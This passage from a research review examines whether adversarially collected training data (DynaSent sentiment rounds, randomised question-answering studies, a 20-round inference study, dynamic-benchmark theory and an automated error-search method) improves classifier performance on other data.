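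Model 1 was trained on about one-seventh as many Yelp and Amazon reviews as Model 0. The quantity may matter less than the selection, since T5 reached about 91% accuracy on Amazon reviews after training on only 30,000. But Yuan and colleagues tested T5 on reviews with one, three or five stars, while Potts and colleagues removed the two- and four-star reviews from Model 1's training data and kept them in the tests. A four-star review with a few reservations can look much like a three-star one. If Model 1 labelled many such reviews neutral, its scores on the positive and negative classes would fall, as they did. The doubled share of neutral training examples would also make it more likely to label reviews neutral.

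The training texts also got shorter. Whole reviews made up about 96% of Model 0's training examples, while single sentences and phrases made up about 74% of Model 1's. This fits the results, since the score on SST, which consists of single sentences, barely changed while the scores on whole reviews fell. The published scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, so the losses are no stronger evidence that Round 1 harmed the model than the gain is that Round 1 taught it about sentiment.

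The shift to single sentences could also explain part of the gain. Model 0 had learned from Yelp mainly through whole reviews and their star ratings, and had never trained on Yelp sentences that people had labelled individually. Round 1 supplied more than 94,000 of these. A similar number of labelled sentences chosen at random might have helped a great deal too. Only half of the Round 1 sample came from cases where Model 0's prediction conflicted with the star rating, so the round is only partly a collection of likely errors.

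An experiment with ELECTRA suggests that a model can do fairly well on Round 1 without changing how it represents sentences. Beno kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it, using SST and both rounds of DynaSent. The smaller version of ELECTRA reached a macro F1 of 70.9 on Round 1, compared with 82.1 when he trained the whole network. The pretrained network therefore already contained the information needed for a score of about 71, without having trained on sentiment labels, and the classifier learned how to use it from the labelled sentences. The classifier had two hidden layers and could learn more than a simple mapping, and ELECTRA was not Model 0. Still, some of Model 1's gain may likewise come from learning how this dataset assigns labels to single sentences.

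### Comparisons that would settle the question

To find out what the difficult sentences contributed, researchers could train several copies of RoBERTa on the same review data and change only what they add. One copy would get the Round 1 sentences, another an equal number of randomly chosen Yelp sentences labelled by the same process, and a third nothing. They would also need test sentences that no model had helped to choose, and versions of the older test sets relabelled under DynaSent's definitions. Different results would support different conclusions:

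| Comparison | Result | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Training on Round 1 or on random sentences, tested on random Yelp sentences | about equal | the search for difficult sentences added nothing for ordinary text |
| | Round 1 better | difficult sentences teach more per label |
| | Round 1 worse | the search gave a misleading picture of ordinary text |
| Training with or without Round 1, tested on random Yelp sentences | clearly better with it | the gain extends beyond the sentences that the search favoured |
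| | no difference | the gain is confined to sentences like those in Round 1 |
| Training with or without Round 1, tested on relabelled film and product reviews | better with it | the original labels hid a gain |
| | no difference | the gain does not extend to these reviews |
| | worse with it | the added sentences did real harm on these reviews |

Even on relabelled tests, a model trained on Round 1 would have an advantage, because its training labels follow the new definitions. A separate comparison of the models on texts that are positive under both sets of labels, or negative under both, would help. The SST development set has 726 such sentences. A model that did better on those would have learned something other than a new meaning of "neutral".

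Potts and colleagues ran none of these comparisons. Model 1 differs from Model 0 in too many ways to serve as a copy that differs only in the Round 1 sentences. They released the relabelled SST development set with DynaSent but report no score on it for either model. Testing both models on it would require no new labels and would at least show whether there is an improvement that the flat SST scores don't reflect.

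Another easy check could use the existing Round 1 data, which include Model 0's predictions and the star ratings. Researchers could train one model on sentences where the prediction and rating disagreed and another on an equal number where they agreed. Neither group would be a random sample of Yelp sentences, but a large difference between the models would suggest that the choice of sentences matters.

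Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle to the full experiment. At the rate Potts and colleagues paid, five labels for each of 3,600 random test sentences would cost about $450, or $600 if a quarter of the responses were discarded, as with DynaSent. Five labels for each of 94,459 random training sentences would cost about $16,000 with the same share discarded, before platform fees. A comparison with 10,000 sentences of each kind would be much cheaper and might be enough.

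Mohanty and colleagues later trained on DynaSent alone, and Beno trained on a mixture of DynaSent and SST, but neither study included a matched set of random sentences or relabelled the outside tests. The closest controlled evidence comes from other tasks, mainly question answering, where researchers have randomly assigned people to write questions either with or without trying to fool a model.

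## Whether training on adversarial examples helps on other data

The main controlled studies of adversarial training data cover question answering and natural language inference, not sentiment. Their findings about how people's writing changes when they try to fool a model probably apply to sentiment too. The size of any gain or loss from training on such data is less likely to carry over, because it depends on the task, the texts and the tests.

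The earlier sentiment results don't settle the question. Model 1 did worse on Yelp and Amazon, but there were too many possible causes. Training on revised film reviews improved accuracy on other data, but the editors who revised them were not trying to fool a model.

### A randomised study of question writers

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues had 741 people write questions about short passages. The researchers randomly assigned each writer to try to fool BERT, try to fool ELECTRA, or write ordinary questions with no model involved. Without random assignment, more skilled writers might have chosen the harder task, and their skill could have explained any difference in the data.

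All three groups worked from the same pool of passages, the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles. They wrote five questions per passage and marked each answer in the text. Everyone earned 75 cents per passage, and those writing against a model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong.

The researchers then built three training sets of equal size. For example, if two of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, they put those two in the first set, two picked at random from all five in the second, and two ordinary questions about the same passage in the third. Each set had about 11,300 questions. They also built three such sets for ELECTRA, with about 14,600 questions each.

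Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on these sets and ran each experiment ten times. They tested the models on three older adversarial sets from the "Beat the AI" project and on 12 outside datasets, most of which were not written to fool a model. The table gives RoBERTa's exact-match scores, the percentage of questions where its answer exactly matched the reference answer. The average in the last row is calculated from the results on the 12 outside datasets.

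| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random questions written against BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, written against BiDAF (an older network) | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| Adversarial, written against BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| Adversarial, written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SearchQA | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
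| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of the 12 outside datasets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

Compared with training on ordinary questions, training on questions that had fooled BERT raised RoBERTa's scores on the older adversarial sets by 6.3 to 10.2 points. (The paper's text gives slightly lower gains: 6.2 to 9.3.) But it lowered RoBERTa's scores on 11 of the 12 outside datasets. The exception was DROP, which requires arithmetic and whose questions were also written to fool a model.

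Training on the questions that fooled a model lowered the average scores of BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa on the outside datasets by 5.9 to 9.8 points. Training on random questions from the same writers lowered them by 1.3 to 3.0 points, and it helped RoBERTa on the older adversarial sets about as much as training on the successful questions did. The benefit therefore seems to come from writers trying to fool a model, and most of the harm from keeping only the questions that succeed.

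Wrong answers marked by the question writers may explain part of this harm. The sets of successful questions contain about 13,600 of the roughly 50,000 that people wrote against BERT. If writers had marked a wrong answer for 3% of the 50,000, and BERT had disagreed with them each time, those 1,500 questions would all count as successes and make up 11% of the 13,600. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, so some of these errors probably remain.

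The writers also learned to ask fewer "when" and "who" questions. Among 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 50 and 159 among 1,130 questions that had fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at dates and names, so writers had a financial reason to ask about something else. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore has fewer common, easy questions to learn from.

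People who write sentences to fool a sentiment classifier have a similar reason to avoid plain praise and complaint. DynaSent's Round 2 reduces this problem in two ways. It keeps failed attempts as well as successful ones, which makes it more like the study's random questions than its successful ones. Its writers also mostly edited existing sentences, which Kaushik and colleagues recommend, citing DynaSent as an example. Their study is less informative about Round 1, where a program selected sentences that reviewers had already written.

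### Twenty rounds on ten passages

A single round of adversarial data collection may be too short a test. When researchers retrain the target model after each round, tricks that fooled the earlier model stop working, and writers have to find new ones. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested this idea with 20 rounds of data collection for natural language inference in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*.

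Many rounds on a broad task would have cost too much, so they used just ten passages from old books, on subjects such as yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. Crowdworkers wrote sentences that either followed from a passage or did not. Separate groups worked under three conditions:

- no model;
- a static model, which stayed the same for all 20 rounds;
- a dynamic model, which the researchers retrained after every round on everything collected under that condition.

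Each condition produced 550 sentences per round. At least three other workers checked each sentence's label, which left 7,684 sentences written without a model, 7,102 written against the static model and 6,911 written against the dynamic one. Both the target models and the final models started from a RoBERTa-large already trained on several ordinary inference datasets.

For the main test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 new sentences about the same passages without consulting a model. They later removed 21 because too few crowdworkers chose the intended label. After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences still had the highest accuracy, but it soon stopped improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the dynamic data led with 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences, which implies that the latter was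 about 79% accurate.

The advantage partly carried over to ALBERT, another pretrained network, which had not been a target. Its accuracy was 83.1% after training on the ordinary sentences, 84.6% after the static data and 85.8% after the dynamic data. It made 16% fewer errors with dynamic than with ordinary data, a smaller reduction than RoBERTa's.

Wallace and colleagues found that the dynamic data had a slightly wider vocabulary, longer sentences and more complex grammar than the ordinary data. It also contained fewer cues to the label. A classifier given only the written sentence, without the passage, predicted the label correctly 69.7% of the time for the dynamic data and 75.4% for the ordinary data.

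However, the test covered the same ten passages as the training data, with roughly 700 training sentences for each, so the 26% measures only how well a model learned those passages. On HANS, which tests whether models rely on word overlap, and on an ordinary inference test drawn from other kinds of text, all three training methods gave similar results. None did noticeably better than the initial model, which had seen none of the new sentences.

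A comparable sentiment study might collect 700 sentences about each of ten restaurants and test models on new sentences about those restaurants. A gain on that test would not show that the models could handle reviews of films or dentists. Sentiment does have the advantage that expressions of approval recur across subjects, while a fact about Faraday's mother helps with only one passage. Wallace and colleagues don't assume that their result will generalise, so they call for similar experiments on sentiment analysis.

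### A question-answering study with the opposite result

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) also randomly assigned people to write questions with or without a target model. The target was a much stronger version of ELECTRA, already trained on earlier adversarial questions. They collected 2,000 questions for each condition and trained ordinary ELECTRA models on them. The scores below are question-answering F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

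| Test questions | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, a standard dataset | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| Adversarial, written against BiDAF | 43.5 | 53.0 |
| Adversarial, written against BERT | 28.3 | 34.2 |
| Adversarial, written against RoBERTa | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| Average of 12 outside datasets | 52.0 | 58.8 |

The outside datasets were the same 12 that Kaushik and colleagues had used, but here the adversarial data raised scores on all of them. The gains ranged from 0.1 points on the outside collection's SQuAD questions to 20.1 points on SearchQA.

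Each figure seems to come from one selected model, and results from training on only 2,000 examples can vary a lot from run to run. But the study includes 18 other conditions, in which a language model suggested questions that the writers could accept, edit or ignore. Across all 20 conditions, each of the 16 with a target model had a higher average on the outside datasets (54.5 to 58.8) than any of the four without one (52.0 to 54.3). Variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain the direction of the result.

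The size of the gain is less certain. For the three kinds of suggestion tested both with and without a target model, the target model added 4.0, 0.7 and 5.2 points. The average, 3.3, is about half the gain of 6.8 in the main comparison.

Very few of the adversarial questions fooled the target model. The validated fooling rate was 1.86%, or about 37 questions in a set of 2,000, compared with 0.63% for the ordinary questions. Such a small number is unlikely to account for the whole improvement. In one of the conditions with suggestions, the rate rose to 9.53%, but the average outside score was 55.5, lower than with unassisted adversarial writing. This supports the view that trying to fool a model makes the data more useful even when the attempt fails.

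### What could reconcile the results

| | Kaushik and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues | Bartolo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | question answering | natural language inference | question answering |
| Rounds | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Training examples per condition | 11,300 or 14,600 | about 7,000 | 2,000 |
| Checking of labels | about a fifth of the questions | every sentence | every question |
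| Main test beyond adversarial data | 12 outside datasets | expert sentences on the training passages | 12 outside datasets |
| Effect of adversarial data there | usually worse | better after many rounds | better |

The number of rounds could explain why Wallace and colleagues found a benefit where Kaushik and colleagues mostly found harm, but not why Bartolo and colleagues found a benefit after a single round. But their target model had already learned from earlier adversarial questions, so their writers faced something like the target of a later round. Writers may rely on a few narrow tricks when the target is weak, but they have to try many things when it is strong.

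The amount of data does not explain the pattern either. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that adversarial data help most when examples are few, but in the inference study, ordinary data still worked better after four rounds, when each condition had only about 1,400 to 1,500 checked sentences. The models' different starting points may matter more. The inference models had already trained on large ordinary datasets, while the question-answering models learned the task from the new examples alone.

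The results may also differ because the studies chose their training examples differently. Bartolo and colleagues trained on nearly all valid questions, most of which the target model had answered correctly. The closest match in the earlier study is the random set, which was only slightly worse as training data than ordinary questions. Better checking of answers could have turned this small loss into a gain, but nobody has tested this by checking every question in the older data.

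Researchers often recommend mixing adversarial and ordinary data. Kaushik and colleagues tried this by adding each new set to the 23,100 ordinary questions on which they had trained their target models. These are RoBERTa's exact-match scores, with the outside averages again calculated from the separate results:

| Training data | Questions from the original source | Average of 12 outside datasets |
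|---|---|---|
| Original questions only | 73.5 | 46.6 |
| Questions that fooled BERT only | 41.4 | 38.0 |
| Original plus questions that fooled BERT | 72.6 | 42.2 |
| Original plus random questions written against BERT | 72.8 | 47.0 |
| Original plus new ordinary questions | 73.0 | 47.7 |

Mixing restored almost all of the accuracy on the original source. On the outside datasets, however, RoBERTa scored 4.4 points lower with the successful questions added than without them, a drop that testing only on the original data would not have revealed. Adding the random questions caused no such drop, but adding ordinary questions helped slightly more.

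When Bartolo and colleagues added 2,000 SQuAD questions to both training sets, the advantage of adversarial data on the outside datasets fell from 6.8 to 4.0 points, and the small loss on SQuAD disappeared. Part of the original advantage may therefore have come from variety that ordinary questions from a second source can also provide.

Differences in the variety of examples could explain much of the disagreement between studies. In the inference study, repeatedly retraining the model led writers to produce a wider range of sentences. In the randomised question-answering study, the model stayed fixed and writers earned a bonus each time they fooled it, which led them away from dates and names. Both results fit the earlier finding that revised examples can do harm when they cover only a few kinds of edit.

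For sentiment, these studies support keeping failed attempts, checking every label, and mixing in ordinary sentences from several sources. They don't show that a mixture with adversarial sentences would work better than an equally large and varied mixture without them. The meaning of "neutral" also varies between sentiment datasets. This is much less of a problem in the question-answering studies, because an answer marked in a passage means much the same in every dataset.

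### Why more rounds may not keep helping

If one round is too few, it is tempting to continue until a classifier makes no mistakes. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, examine that plan mathematically. Their basic model repeats these steps:

1. Researchers train a classifier that gets at most a share ε of the current training data wrong.
2. People find the texts that it gets wrong, out of all the texts that matter, and sample evenly from them.
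3. The researchers combine the initial data and all the collections of errors so far, in equal shares, and train the next classifier on the mixture.

At the end, all the classifiers vote on each text. The model assumes unlimited data, people who can find every kind of error, and correct labels that some available classifier could reproduce perfectly. These assumptions are more favorable than real conditions, so a limit that appears even under them deserves attention.

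If ε were zero, each new classifier would correctly classify every example that the earlier ones got wrong. No two classifiers would misclassify the same example, so a majority vote of three would always be correct.

Now suppose that ε is above zero and the initial data are representative. The first classifier is wrong on at most a fraction ε of all texts. The second trains on a mixture that gives half its weight to the first one's errors. It can repeat at most a fraction 2ε of those errors, because a larger share would push its error on the mixture above ε. The two classifiers are therefore both wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of all texts.

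The third classifier trains on three equal parts, so it can repeat at most 3ε of the errors in each earlier collection. It shares at most 3ε² with the first classifier. The second may be wrong on as much as 2ε of all texts, so the overlap between the second and third is at most 6ε². A vote of three fails only where at least two are wrong:

error of the vote ≤ 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

When ε is 5%, this is 2.75%, compared with 5% for the first classifier alone. The paper's theorem gives only the order of magnitude, ε², and adds a term for unrepresentative initial data.

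More rounds don't improve the guarantee because each old collection becomes a smaller share of the training data. The twentieth classifier trains on a mixture of 20 equal parts, so if its target error rate ε is 5%, it could get one entire part wrong and still meet the target. It may then repeat mistakes that earlier rounds had corrected, a form of forgetting. Shirali and colleagues prove that with three or more rounds and any choice of weights, there are cases in which the vote's error is at least ε²/8.

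This result concerns the worst case, so a project won't necessarily stall after three rounds, and at an ε of 5% the proven error floor is only 0.03%. The best model in the 20-round inference study still made errors on 15.6% of the test sentences, so the theorem neither explains its remaining errors nor conflicts with its progress in later rounds. That study also tested single models rather than a vote.

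To see whether stalling occurs outside the worst case, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on a set of labelled images and on SNLI. They kept only examples that an initial model had labelled correctly, so a perfect solution existed. They gave more weight to each new classifier's errors instead of having people search for them. The vote's error never settled at zero in either simulation. In the image simulation, runs that started badly tended to stay worse than the others, however long they continued.

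The theory gives no reason to think that DynaSent reached a natural limit after two rounds. A vote of three classifiers would need one trained on both rounds, in addition to Models 0 and 1. But the theory's assumption of correct labels fits sentiment poorly, because some sentences have no clear label.

Suppose that 4% of texts are so ambiguous that their positive or negative label is effectively random. A classifier will get about half of them wrong, or 2% of all texts. If it also gets 1% of the clear texts wrong, that is another 0.96% of all texts. About two-thirds of its errors are then ambiguous texts, so a search for errors fills the next training set with them. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of randomly labelled texts exceeds ε, those texts can come to occupy a substantial part of the training data.

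In DynaSent, the share of sentences with a mixed majority or no majority similarly rises from 15% of the training set in Round 1 to 30% in Round 2. The mixed sentences fit none of the three labels, but they are not random noise. They can be identified because five people labeled each sentence, whereas a theory that assigns one label per text leaves them out.

Shirali and colleagues also propose a hierarchical design that treats a vote of three classifiers as a single classifier. People search for the errors of that vote, and another sequence of three rounds starts on a mixture that includes those errors. After three such sequences, a final vote combines the results of the three votes. The error can then fall to the order of ε³, which is about 0.01% instead of 0.25% when ε is 5%, ignoring constant factors. The nine classifiers have to be trained one after another, because separate teams working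 in parallel might keep finding the same errors. For a sentiment benchmark that stopped after two rounds, the cost of collection would be a more immediate obstacle than the theoretical limit.

### Automated searches for useful errors

Language models could make many rounds of adversarial data collection much cheaper by writing the examples and checking the labels. In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) built such a system for natural language inference. A Llama 4 model reads a few labelled examples and writes new sentences with a specified label. The system keeps a sentence if a RoBERTa classifier gets it wrong and three other language models all agree with the intended label.

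A program then groups the errors by similarity, so that mistakes with negation, for example, might end up together. Another program, called a contextual bandit, chooses which groups to use for training. It receives a description of each group, makes a choice, and adjusts its future choices according to the reward that follows:

reward = gain on difficult examples − a penalty for forgetting − a penalty for the amount of data

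Forgetting is any loss of accuracy on ordinary validation data after retraining. If accuracy rises by 3 points on difficult examples and falls by 2 on ordinary ones, the reward with equal weights is 1 before the data penalty. The selection process therefore accounts for forgetting as it runs, whereas the question-answering studies checked for it only afterwards. However, the mixing results above suggest that the ordinary data should come from several sources, because accuracy can recover on the original source without recovering on others.

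The best version of the system trained on four adversarial examples for each original one:

| Test | Before retraining | Adversarial examples only | Four adversarial per original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, the original source | 88.5 | 90.5 | 92.6 |
| Adversarial NLI | 75.0 | 79.1 | 81.0 |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 54.7 | 69.2 | 72.0 |

Accuracy on SNLI rose even when the training mixture contained no original examples, so there was no sign of forgetting on that test. However, RoBERTa had already trained on SNLI before it saw the adversarial examples, while the models trained only on adversarial questions in the question-answering studies had not trained on the original data first.

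The starting scores make these gains hard to interpret. A RoBERTa classifier trained on SNLI scores only 55% on MultiNLI but 75% on Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to defeat such models. Phang and colleagues had found that most models trained only on ordinary inference data scored near chance (about 33%) on Adversarial NLI. In the same results table as the gains, a small T5 model trained on synthetic data shows the expected order, with 33% on Adversarial NLI and 82% on MultiNLI. Until someone explains why RoBERTa's scores are in the opposite order, the 17-point gain on MultiNLI is weak evidence that the method helps on other kinds of text.

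It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from selecting sentences that RoBERTa mislabelled. Accuracy on MultiNLI reached 67.2% even when the generator saw no labelled examples and the system did not filter its output. Kazoom and colleagues also compare their method with training on about 685,000 synthetic examples from another project, which raised MultiNLI accuracy only to 57.6%, but a different model wrote those examples in a different way. A closer control would use the same generator and the same number of checked sentences, including ones that RoBERTa labelled correctly.

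The same procedure could produce sentiment sentences, but requiring language models to agree unanimously would remove some of the most useful ones. Prompted GPT-4o mislabels about one DynaSent sentence in five. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would accept only 51% of correctly labelled sentences. If they always made the same errors, they would accept 80%. Either way, the rejected sentences would include those that language models tend to mislabel, such as subtle sarcasm. The remaining data might still improve a small classifier, but people would have to label some of the rejected sentences to find out which ones the judges had wrongly rejected.
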